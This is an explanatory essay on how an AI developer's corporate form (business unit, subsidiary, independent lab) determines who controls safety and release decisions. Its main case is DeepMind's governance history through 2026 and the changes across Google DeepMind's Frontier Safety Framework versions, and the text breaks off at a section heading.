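# How an AI research group's corporate status affects its safety priorities

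## Who holds which powers in a business unit, a subsidiary and an independent lab

A few research groups build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and these groups differ in corporate status. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and Meta and Microsoft also build models in their own divisions. xAI began as a separate company and is now a division of the rocket maker SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that no other operating company controls. Corporate status affects safety because it determines who can give orders to whom, including who can postpone a model that fails a safety test and who, if anyone, can release it anyway.

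A business unit is a part of a company that has its own managers and budget but no decision rights it can legally enforce against the company. A subsidiary is a legally separate company with its own directors, and another company owns all or most of its shares. An independent lab is an AI developer that no other operating company controls, though investors and cloud suppliers may influence it. "Parent company" means the company that owns a subsidiary or contains a business unit.

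### What each form gives a research group

The basic difference is legal personality, the capacity of an organisation to own things and make binding promises in its own name. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter lets a corporation hold property, sign contracts, borrow money, sue and be sued. A business unit can do none of this in its own name. If the head of a unit and the parent's chief executive agree that the unit will control its own releases, the only legal party to the agreement is the company, which cannot sue itself if it breaks the agreement.

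| | Business unit | Wholly owned subsidiary | Independent lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | None | Yes | Yes |
| Board | None with legal powers | Its own, chosen by the parent | Its own, chosen by its shareholders |
| Budget | The parent's managers set it | Its board approves it, often from the parent's money | Its board approves it, from investors' and customers' money |
| Hiring and dismissing the head | The parent's chief executive | Its board, which the parent can replace | Its board |
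| Ownership of models | The parent | Either company, depending on their contracts | The lab |
| Computing power | The parent's | Often the parent's | Its own, or rented from cloud suppliers |

The table shows default powers, which lawyers can change most for a subsidiary. The budget row can also make a business unit look more independent than it is. The unit's managers may spend billions, but the money belongs to the parent, whose managers can withdraw it.

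### Titles and legal entities

All three kinds of group can have a "CEO", but the title means different things in each. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's bylaws or board set its officers' titles and duties. In a business unit, the parent's management grants the chief executive's title and can withdraw it. On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, until then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the unit's staff that Hassabis would become its chair and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis presented the handover as his own decision. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the restructuring followed model delays and a string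 of high-profile exits. On either account, Pichai did not legally need the consent of a board at the unit, because a business unit has no board of its own.

The unit also doesn't match a company on the public register. DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company, still exists, but Hassabis is not a director. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 list two, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. All of the company's £1,325 million turnover came from research it did for other Alphabet companies, and it relies on a written assurance from Google LLC of at least twelve months' financial support. Its tangible assets came to £176,000, so the machines that train Google's models are almost certainly on another company's books. The balance sheet doesn't show who owns the models, because the company writes off its research costs as it incurs them. According to DeepMind's *Directors'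 Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, and management makes the day-to-day operating decisions.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form Google DeepMind. This was a large reorganisation for the people working there, but the British company's accounts record that it had no impact on the company's operations. In July 2026 Bohan was still approving the company's routine filings, including DeepMind's *Published reports* (2026) on how promptly it pays suppliers. The existence of a separate legal company with "DeepMind" in its name is therefore poor evidence that anyone on its board decides when to release a Gemini model, Google's main AI product.

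### What a parent can do to a subsidiary's board

A research group that is a separate company, with an active board that decides on releases, has strong protection on paper. Under Delaware law the board manages the corporation, so even a sole shareholder does not run it directly. But the rules on whom directors must serve and who can remove them take away most of this protection.

The leading case on the directors' duty arose from a spin-off by Panhandle Eastern, a natural gas pipeline company. In August 1986 its board decided to distribute the shares of its wholly owned subsidiary, Anadarko, to Panhandle's shareholders on 1 October. On 30 September, Anadarko's board met to vote on rewriting its contracts with Panhandle. Anadarko later said that one change settled money Panhandle owed it for less than ten cents on the dollar. Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving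 unfair contracts would breach their duty to the people about to become Anadarko's shareholders. The directors approved the contracts by three votes to two. The three who voted in favour were Panhandle's chief executive, its chairman and an officer of two other Panhandle subsidiaries, and all three then resigned. The new board voted unanimously to rescind the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

Anadarko lost *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*. Justice Walsh (1988) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary have only one obligation, to run it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". The future shareholders therefore had no claim on the board's loyalty until the shares changed hands, and the counsel's warning had no legal force.

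The case was about money and is hard to read as a ruling on safety, but it has two lessons for AI subsidiaries. First, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary who delay a model out of concern for the public must be able to justify the delay as good for the parent. Often they can, since a disaster would be very bad for the parent too. Second, a parent's contractual promise to give its subsidiary control over releases may not last. The Anadarko contracts were also between a parent and its subsidiary, and the parent's own executives, acting as directors of the subsidiary, voted to give them up.

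Removing directors is simpler. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can dismiss any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. *Avoiding Tripwires*, a guide by the law firm Thompson Hine, gives two exceptions: boards whose directors serve staggered terms, where shareholders normally need a cause, and cumulative voting, which lets minority shareholders pool their votes behind one candidate. According to *No Fair in Delaware*, by the law firm Potter Anderson, a parent that owns at least 90% of a subsidiary can also merge it out of existence without any process at the subsidiary. Selling a few ordinary shares to outsiders therefore does little to protect a subsidiary from its parent.

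British law is nearly the same. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006), directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders, while having regard to matters such as long-term consequences and the effect on the community. In a wholly owned subsidiary, the only member is the parent. A company can adopt purposes other than its members' benefit, which its directors must then pursue, but a parent that owns all the shares can generally rewrite the company's constitution. Section 168 of the same Act lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote at a meeting, regardless of any agreement between the company and that director, though the director has a right to notice and to speak.

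A separate company is independent only if someone sets it up to be, and Delaware law offers several ways to do so. The charter (the company's founding document) can create a class of shares with the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others. For example, if a parent elects four of seven directors and an outside safety trust elects three, the parent's directors win 4–3 whenever the two groups disagree. If each of the trust's directors has two votes, the trust's directors win 6–4, even if the parent owns nearly all the shares and takes nearly all the profit.

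Contracts can impose similar limits. Under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a corporation can agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take a specified action, such as releasing a model above some level of danger, without the consent of a named person or body. Such a contract cannot override the charter. It also offers little protection if the parent is the only shareholder, because the parent, which would have to enforce the promise, is the one that wants to be rid of it. The share-class device has the same weakness when the parent holds every class. Both devices need an outsider who has a legal right to enforce the limit and is willing to use it.

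### What a public benefit corporation adds

Some AI developers have chosen to be public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose stated in the charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. An AI company could name the safe development of AI as its purpose, and its directors could then give up revenue for safety without having to argue that doing so will eventually benefit shareholders.

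The form permits much more than it requires. Directors can easily satisfy the balancing duty, because their decision need only be informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The people the purpose is meant to help have no claim on the directors. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

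Only shareholders can ask a court to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if its stock trades on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a private lab worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion. If the same lab went public, the threshold would fall to $2 million, and a single wealthy critic could buy enough shares to sue.

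The balancing duty is harder to enforce in a subsidiary. If the parent owns all the shares, nobody else can reach the 2% threshold, so only the parent can complain that the subsidiary has neglected the public. The duty does formally change the rule in the Anadarko case, because the directors must now weigh more than the parent's interest. In practice, this helps directors who already want to be careful but puts almost no pressure on those who don't.

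### Five safety decisions

"Safety priorities" is a loose phrase. The comparison of labs gets easier if it follows five decisions that every developer has to make somehow:

1. Release: whether to make a model available, delay it, restrict it or withhold it.
2. Thresholds for stopping: which test results should halt a launch or further training. Developers usually set these out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding one.
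3. Staff and computing power for safety work.
4. Publication of test results, including the embarrassing ones.
5. Acceptable uses: what customers, armed forces among them, may do with the model.

Different powers matter for different decisions. Whoever controls the budget decides how much computing power safety work gets, often without a meeting about safety. If a safety team asks for ten thousand chips and the finance department allots two thousand, the finance department has made a safety decision. Another decision depends on who signs the contracts with customers, which a business unit cannot do in its own name. The chain of command is easiest to trace for release decisions.

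### A dangerous capability two weeks before launch

In this example, a developer plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, its testers find that the model can give a novice workable help in making a dangerous pathogen, which the developer's safety framework lists as a reason to hold a model back. The head of safety wants six weeks to fix the problem, but the sales staff have already promised the model to customers. The paragraphs below describe who could decide whether to delay the launch under company law alone. A developer's internal rules can add steps, and AI statutes can add duties.

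In a business unit, the head of safety takes the result to the head of the unit, who can postpone the launch if the parent's chief executive has left such decisions to the unit. The chief executive can immediately reverse the postponement or replace the head of the unit. Only the parent's board can overrule the chief executive, and it answers to the parent's shareholders. The safety framework does not change this, because it is company policy and the management that adopted it can amend it. The testers have some influence because they understand the result better than anyone above them. If that fails, the head of the unit can still resign or object in public.

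In a wholly owned subsidiary, the chief executive can postpone the launch, and the subsidiary's board can back the delay or overrule it. The parent's managers have no formal right to command the subsidiary's staff, so they have to go through that board. The directors might refuse to launch because they honestly believe a mass poisoning would cost the parent far more than six weeks of sales. In Delaware, the parent can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, appoint others and still launch on the 15th.

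In Britain, notice rules delay a parent company that wants to remove a subsidiary's director. LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a law firm's guide, gives the special notice period as 28 days and says the vote must take place at a general meeting. The Insolvency Service's *Decision making and meetings* (2011), a government manual, states that a written resolution cannot remove a director before their term ends. If the parent gives notice on the 2nd, the earliest vote is around the 30th, so the head of safety gets about two weeks of the six-week launch delay requested.

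Even that depends on the parent having no quicker way to remove directors. Section 168 leaves any other power of removal intact, and a subsidiary's constitution may let the parent dismiss directors by letter. An April 2024 copy of Companies House's *Persons with significant control* register shows that DeepMind Holdings Limited has at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies Limited and the right to appoint or remove its directors. The entry doesn't give the basis of that right, which could be a special clause or the shares themselves. A parent may not need to change the board at all. If the model is already on the parent's servers, the parent's engineers can launch it as the parent's own product. If the subsidiary owns the model, it could object in law, but the subsidiary would have to bring the claim, and the parent controls it.

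If an outside trust holds a class of shares that elects a majority of the subsidiary's directors, the parent cannot remove those directors without cause, and the delay stands. The parent can still put pressure on them by cutting the money or computing power for the next model, unless a contract guarantees both.

In an independent lab, the chief executive can postpone the launch, but the board can overrule that decision and order the launch. The board can also insist on a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. The lab has no parent company, so investors who want the model out on the 15th would have to assemble a majority of the votes and replace the directors. This is slow when shareholders are scattered, and harder still if directors' terms are staggered or a special class of shareholders elects some of them. An investor or cloud supplier can threaten to withhold the next round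 of funding or chips, and the board may well give in, but it can refuse. If one founder holds most of the votes, however, that founder can replace the directors much as a parent company could.

If the independent lab is also a public benefit corporation, its directors can record danger to the public as their reason for delaying the launch, and a shareholder who sued over lost sales would be unlikely to win. The same lenient legal standard would protect the directors if they considered the test result and voted to launch on the 15th.

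## DeepMind as a Google subsidiary, 2014 to 2023

Google bought DeepMind, then a small AI company in London, in January 2014 and kept its research teams separate from Google's own until 2023. During those nine years, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, tried to use the company's separate legal status to limit what Google could do with DeepMind's technology. They obtained a promise about weapons and surveillance, a safety board that met once, and two term sheets for a restructuring that never happened. A term sheet outlines a deal and usually isn't binding until lawyers turn it into a contract.

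The main account of the negotiations is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the book is a good source on what the founders wanted but probably a weaker one on what Google's executives thought. A 2021 Wall Street Journal report and DeepMind's filings at Companies House, the British company register, offer a partial check on the book's account.

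### What Google promised in 2014

Google paid a reported $650 million for DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Google promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance, and it also agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. Hassabis told The Verge that under the agreement DeepMind would also keep pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. The promise about weapons and surveillance covered only acceptable uses, one of the five safety decisions that every developer faces. It gave DeepMind no control over budgets, computing power or the release of Google's products.

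The promise was also hard to enforce because the sellers who cared most about it had just become Google's employees. A buyer normally makes such promises to the sellers, so the sellers are the ones who can sue if the buyer breaks them.

DeepMind's three founders also left its board within days of the sale. Companies House filings show that a new director, Daniel Brunton, was appointed on 29 January 2014 and that all three founders' directorships ended on 3 February. Hassabis continued to run the research, but other people now held the directors' legal powers. The two most recent directors on the Companies House list of officers give addresses at Google's offices in Dublin and California. The founders later spent years asking for three seats on a new board.

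### The safety board

Suleyman pushed hardest for the safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. Google never disclosed who sat on the board or what it could decide. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), an article in The Verge, cites a 2019 report in The Economist that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created.

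If that is right, the board had very large power over AGI, which did not exist, but no say over the less capable systems that DeepMind built. Its power would take effect only once someone declared that a system was AGI. This is a serious weakness in a safety rule, because the people building a system usually know most about what it can do, and here they (or their parent company) would have had a reason to say that it fell short of the threshold.

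The board met only once, in August 2015, when Elon Musk hosted it at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk had invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013 and has said he did so to monitor progress in AI. Four months after the meeting, he and a group of researchers founded OpenAI, which he helped run and which became DeepMind's main competitor. In 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

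### Project Mario: a board that Alphabet could not outvote

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, which owned Google and several smaller companies. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of these smaller companies, as the self-driving car project Waymo soon was. People familiar with the discussions later told reporters that Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, and other executives opposed this. The executives reportedly argued that AI was too strategically important to separate, and that Waymo could expect many customers while DeepMind had only one, Google.

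DeepMind was formally outside Google. Companies House lists Alphabet itself, with no Google company in between, as the holder of at least 75% of DeepMind's votes from April 2016. But Alphabet could also appoint and remove the directors, so DeepMind's formal position outside Google gave it no protection from its parent. The founders wanted a different board, and their attempt to get one was called Project Mario.

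The first version had a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. As a board of directors, it would by default have controlled all five safety decisions within DeepMind. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members had voted as opposing blocks, either side would have needed two of the three independent members for a majority.

Suppose DeepMind's three directors want to hold back a dangerous model for six weeks and Alphabet's three want to launch it. Under the proposal, two independent directors could impose the delay. For the delay to last, the proposal also needed a rule to stop Alphabet from using its shares to dismiss the directors who had voted for the delay. The outcome would also depend heavily on who chose the independent directors and their successors.

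Even a well-protected board would have had authority only over DeepMind, so its directors could not have stopped Google Brain from building the kind of model they had decided to hold back.

The negotiators got as far as a term sheet in 2016. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, objected that AI was core to Google's business. His objection made commercial sense, because if Google's main products were going to depend on DeepMind's research, a board that could withhold the research could also hold up the products. No redrafting could resolve this, because the founders wanted the board precisely so that it could withhold research. Google's need for AI grew every year from 2016 onwards, which increased the harm a veto could do to its business.

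### Five billion dollars from outside

The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including $1 billion from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to break away from Google, according to three people familiar with the event.

Outside money would have weakened Alphabet's control over one of the five decisions in particular, how much staff and computing power to give safety work. A DeepMind board with its own $5 billion could have paid for safety research that Alphabet's finance department would have cut, and could have afforded to delay a product. The new investors would presumably have expected something in return, though, and might have wanted some say over releases.

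Alphabet held all the voting shares in DeepMind and could refuse to sell them at any price, and the founders could not issue new shares to Hoffman without the approval of a board that Alphabet appointed. Without Alphabet's agreement, they could use the money only by resigning and starting again, without DeepMind's code or its access to Google's computers. The plan strengthened their bargaining position, since Alphabet would not have wanted to lose its best-known AI researchers, but it did not give them a way to take DeepMind with them.

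### The "global interest company"

The next proposal would have made DeepMind a different kind of company, which the founders called a "global interest company". It would have been limited by guarantee, an ordinary British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has no shares. Its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails, and they vote on the matters that shareholders would otherwise vote on.

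For a safety board, this structure has two advantages over the nine-seat plan. The company has no shares, so nobody can buy a majority of them. With a public purpose in the company's constitution, the directors could also have refused to release a model or accept a military contract on the ground that doing so would be bad for the world.

A company limited by guarantee is not necessarily independent, however, because its members can dismiss the directors by majority vote, just as shareholders can. The safety of the plan therefore depended on who the members were. If Alphabet were the only member, it would have as much control as before. If the directors were the only members, as in many charities, no outsider could remove them, even if they were careless.

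A company without shares also cannot raise money by selling them, so it needs gifts, loans or customers. The 2018 term sheet dealt with this by providing $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was generous at the time, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million (about $660 million).

The sum looks much smaller now. DeepMind's accounts put its administrative expenses for 2024 at £1,114 million, roughly $1.4 billion at that year's exchange rates. At that level, an independent DeepMind would have spent almost all of an average year's money on running costs, before any increase. It would probably have gone back to Google for more, or to another large company with spare computing capacity. The supplier could have asked for some control in return, so a fixed sum protects a board's decisions only while it covers the costs.

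### How the talks ended

Neither term sheet is reflected in the ownership records. In November 2019, direct control of DeepMind's shares passed from Alphabet to a new company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, with the same voting power and the same right to appoint and remove directors. Companies House lists two directors of the new company from August 2019: a regional controller (a finance job) in Dublin, and Kenneth Yi, at a Google address in New York. Neither is a DeepMind founder or appears to be an independent safety expert. The change was more likely administrative than a step towards the global interest company.

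A month later Pichai, who had objected in 2016, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. He now ran the parent company that DeepMind was negotiating with.

In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind had told its staff the previous month that the talks were over. Her report, which The Verge summarised, agrees with Mallaby's account on the main point, that the founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. Olson's report came out five years before Mallaby's book and drew on people familiar with the plans, so the core of the story does not depend on what Hassabis told Mallaby.

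Olson also reported that, instead of having its own board, DeepMind would have its future work overseen by Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. Members of such a council owe their jobs to the management whose plans they review, and that management can change the council's membership or rules, though the council can still be strict and its members know the company well. DeepMind's spokesperson described the talks more mildly, as an exploration of different structures within Alphabet, and added that DeepMind still had "operational autonomy". This may well have been true of its research, but operational autonomy normally means that managers run the daily work, and a parent company can grant that while keeping the power to overrule them on anything.

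### The Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health

While the talks went on, DeepMind put a smaller form of outside oversight into practice. In February 2016 it founded DeepMind Health, whose main product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The division appointed a panel of nine unpaid outsiders to review its work. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) recalled that Suleyman had wanted reviewers who "could be angry and critical".

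In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams.

The reviewers had unusual freedom. They signed no non-disclosure agreements, they could commission outside experts at DeepMind's expense, and DeepMind required only that they publish a report each year. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should copy the arrangement. The panel paid for a security audit that found some minor weaknesses, which DeepMind then dealt with. It also urged DeepMind to adopt a firm policy of publishing its contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind put further hospital contracts on its website.

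All of this concerned the publication of findings, one of the five safety decisions. The panel could embarrass DeepMind, but it could not stop a product or block a transfer of data. DeepMind also had some control over who sat on it. The panel's report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) sets out new rules under which the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate reviewers, and Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision, although his work was among the work the panel existed to examine. The reviewers accepted these rules and agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

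In the same report, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet later told it to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could abandon the promises. The law would still bind the division, but many of its commitments went further than the law, and the reviewers asked whether "this could all be ended". They recommended that DeepMind find ways of "entrenching its separation" from Alphabet.

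Suleyman had given assurances that DeepMind would not share health data with its parent. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) that DeepMind needed to make these assurances binding and public, because otherwise nobody could be sure they would last if Suleyman left. He also said in the interview that the company was doing excellent work overall. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges".

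Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it closed the review panel. The reviewers had just drawn up twelve principles for judging the division every year, but they never got to apply them.

Privacy advocates called the transfer a breach of trust, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, while Huppert said he was confident that the hospitals would keep strict control of their patients' data. Both had a point. The hospitals had contracts that restricted what DeepMind could do with the records, and they could enforce those contracts against whoever ran the app. These restrictions remained when the company changed its plans, but the panel's outside review stopped because it depended on a pledge from the company that appointed it.

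### Two explanations for the failure

The simplest explanation of Project Mario's failure is that Google would not give up control. This fits nearly all the events. Google was willing to make a promise, set up a board with no clear powers and discuss term sheets for years, but it refused each time the founders asked for a body that could overrule it. Google could have refused in good faith, because it was covering DeepMind's losses and expected to build its main products on the research. The talks also helped Google, whether or not anyone there intended it, because Hassabis and Legg stayed at the company while the talks continued.

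The other explanation is that some of the people who would have sat on the board had ties to Google's competitors. Musk hosted the safety board and then helped found OpenAI. Hoffman, the largest prospective investor in an independent DeepMind, was one of OpenAI's original donors, and he joined Microsoft's board in 2017, two years before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. A Google executive could reasonably object to giving people like these a deciding vote on the company's most important technology, or even letting them see its plans.

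The founders also had their own interests. People who know Hassabis have said he wanted autonomy partly because he believed he was the scientist best placed to build AI safely. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the conversation, an OpenAI executive proposed that whichever lab came close to AGI should tell the other and the two should then work together. Hassabis preferred to go ahead alone. A board with three DeepMind seats would have limited Alphabet's power but might not have constrained Hassabis much.

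Concern about outsiders' conflicts of interest was a good reason to object to the 2015 board, but a much weaker reason to reject outside oversight in general. Rules can exclude anyone with money in a competing lab, and DeepMind had already found capable reviewers for its health panel who didn't want to build AI themselves. If conflicts of interest had been Google's main worry, it could have asked for different independents. Instead it moved oversight to a council made up mostly of its own executives, who had an interest in seeing Google's products launch. Google's wish for control therefore explains the outcome better, though doubts about Musk and Hoffman probably made it easier to refuse.

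### Hassabis's case for influence

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis later concluded from these years that having a say in the parent company's decisions protects safety better than any governance structure.

This argument has considerable merit. A safety board meets a few times a year, or in this case once, and depends on others for information. The person who runs the research takes part in hundreds of small decisions about staff, computing power and tests, many of which are over before a board would hear of them. A seat inside Google also carries wider influence, because an independent DeepMind could have controlled only its own models while Google Brain carried on without it. When the two groups merged in April 2023, Hassabis became head of the combined group, as Google DeepMind announced.

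Formal structures have also proved less permanent than the founders hoped. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the kind of arrangement DeepMind's founders had asked for, but later restructured to raise money more like an ordinary company.

One objection is that the parent controls the executive's seat. Pichai gave Hassabis authority over all of Google's AI in 2023 and could also take it away. Hassabis's time as the unit's chief executive ended in August 2026. Unlike a director with a protected seat, who can vote against the parent without being removed, an executive who relies on influence has to keep the chief executive's confidence. That gives the executive a reason to save objections for the most important cases and give way on the rest. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether such an executive is quietly preventing bad decisions or has stopped trying.

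The promise about weapons is the best available test because the founders themselves made it a condition of selling. In 2025 Google removed the ban on military uses from its AI principles. Hassabis, who by then had more influence at Google than at any time since the sale, defended the change. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said the company's values were the same as before. He may have sincerely changed his mind about what was safe. If so, his influence worked as he intended, but the promise still depended on his continuing to agree with it.

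A former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a later attempt to rely on influence. The author spent several months asking senior and respected people to help keep the company's commitment against autonomous weapons, and nearly all of them declined. This is one person's account of a failed campaign, and some of those approached, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, held no position at Google. But DeepMind had no independent board to which an employee could complain, so the author had to persuade people one at a time.

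## Google DeepMind as a unit with its own chief executive, 2023 to August 2026

On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis kept the title of chief executive until August 2026. The unit built Gemini during those three years, which gave him influence inside Google of the kind he had come to prefer to a protected board.

### Why Google merged its two AI groups

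In a note to staff, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis gave speed as the main reason for the merger. He wanted closer collaboration, simpler decisions and Google's computing power for the researchers. He also promised to build AI safely, but the appointments he announced were for research and products. Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice president of product. Kavukcuoglu would lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research, and Hassabis and four senior colleagues would choose its members from the merging groups. The board was a committee of employees and had none of the independent seats that DeepMind's founders had wanted in Project Mario.

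Hassabis did not name his manager in the note. But Pichai had created the unit and ran both Google and Alphabet, so it made little difference which company the unit belonged to. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* that Jeff Dean, until then the head of Google's AI research, would stop managing large teams and become chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. James Manyika, another senior Google executive, took over Google Research, which at first kept its responsible AI work outside the new unit.

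Until the end of 2022, Alphabet reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its segment for ventures outside Google. Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023) explains that the company counted DeepMind as a corporate cost from the first quarter of 2023 because DeepMind was working increasingly with the rest of the group. A quarter later, Alphabet put the merged unit in the same category, which also included the finance department, some legal fines and Alphabet's philanthropy.

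A unit in this category doesn't have to show a profit, which should make it easier to pay for safety research that earns nothing, but it also has no income of its own to bargain with. Because Alphabet reports the category as a single figure, investors cannot see what Google DeepMind costs or how much of the money goes to safety.

### What the British company still decided

DeepMind Technologies Limited survived the merger and continued to do research for other Alphabet companies. Its turnover fell by 13% in 2024. Its administrative expenses fell by 20% because other group companies charged it less for services. The directors proposed no dividend, after one of £175 million for 2023. The company gave £3.9 million to academic causes, down from £14.4 million.

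These are the ordinary decisions of a subsidiary's board. In their statement of duties, DeepMind's directors say that management informs Alphabet's board about research collaborations and compliance, and that they then receive the same information. They do not mention any decision about releasing a model. The 2024 accounts also describe Google LLC as an intermediate parent, which means that Alphabet owns DeepMind through Google. In 2015 Hassabis had wanted DeepMind to be a sister company of Google instead.

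### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework, which sets out its rules for dangerous models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. A model reaches one such level if it can give people with modest resources enough help with a biological or chemical weapon to raise the expected harm substantially. Testers look for early signs that a model is approaching a level, and the unit then draws up a response plan.

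Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025) and version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) changed which releases need approval and who gives it.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | What needs approval once a model reaches a level | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
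| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests | No approval step | Nobody named |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a hold | Releases for general availability | "Appropriate" corporate bodies, with three councils as examples |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | No mention of a hold | All releases outside Google, and some large-scale internal use | "The appropriate governance function" |
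| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No mention of a hold | All releases outside Google, and some high-risk internal use | "The appropriate governance function" |

The reviews came to cover more releases, but the commitment to stop weakened. It weakened less than it appears to in the table, because the first version let Google add protocols instead of stopping, and the later versions forbid a release until someone has approved it, which in effect puts the launch on hold. But versions 3.0 and 3.1 no longer mention halting development, and they require safeguards against misuse by customers only before Google releases a model outside the company.

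If testers found two weeks before launch that a model gives a novice workable help with a pathogen, version 3.1 would require staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The governance function would have to accept the safety case before the launch. In judging the risk, it could consider models that other companies have already released. If a competitor's model gives the same help and has weaker safeguards, Google's launch adds less danger.

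This calculation is correct for a single launch, but every developer can make it about every other developer, and then the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. Version 2.0 allowed Google to make a similar comparison when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. Version 3.0 extended it to the decision to launch.

### Who has the last word on a release

Version 2.0 is the only one that names the councils. Two of them belong to the unit:

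- The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures.
- The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules on what it will use AI for. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the unit's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its head of responsibility.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes both councils as advisory. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed the same leaders in early 2026. The third body, the Google Trust & Compliance Council, belongs to Google as a whole. Version 2.0 joins the three names with "and/or", so approval by any one body could apparently be enough.

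Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI gives the clearest account of who decides whether to release a model. A Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind "approves model releases". An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors sits above the forum and makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities, but it does not approve launches. On paper, Google DeepMind therefore makes the final decision on releasing its own models.

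Google describes the forum in a single clause, without saying who its members are, whether the safety staff have a vote or only present their results, or what happens when the forum and a senior executive disagree. Under company law Pichai could overrule the forum, since its authority comes from the management he leads. These documents don't show whether he ever has, or whether anyone at Google would think it normal for him to do so.

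Version 3.1 added one short paragraph on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but does not specify who receives escalated issues. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes other parts of the update but calls this section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment. The criticism seems fair. Google had named three committees a year earlier, even though a company might leave out names because committees change.

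### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

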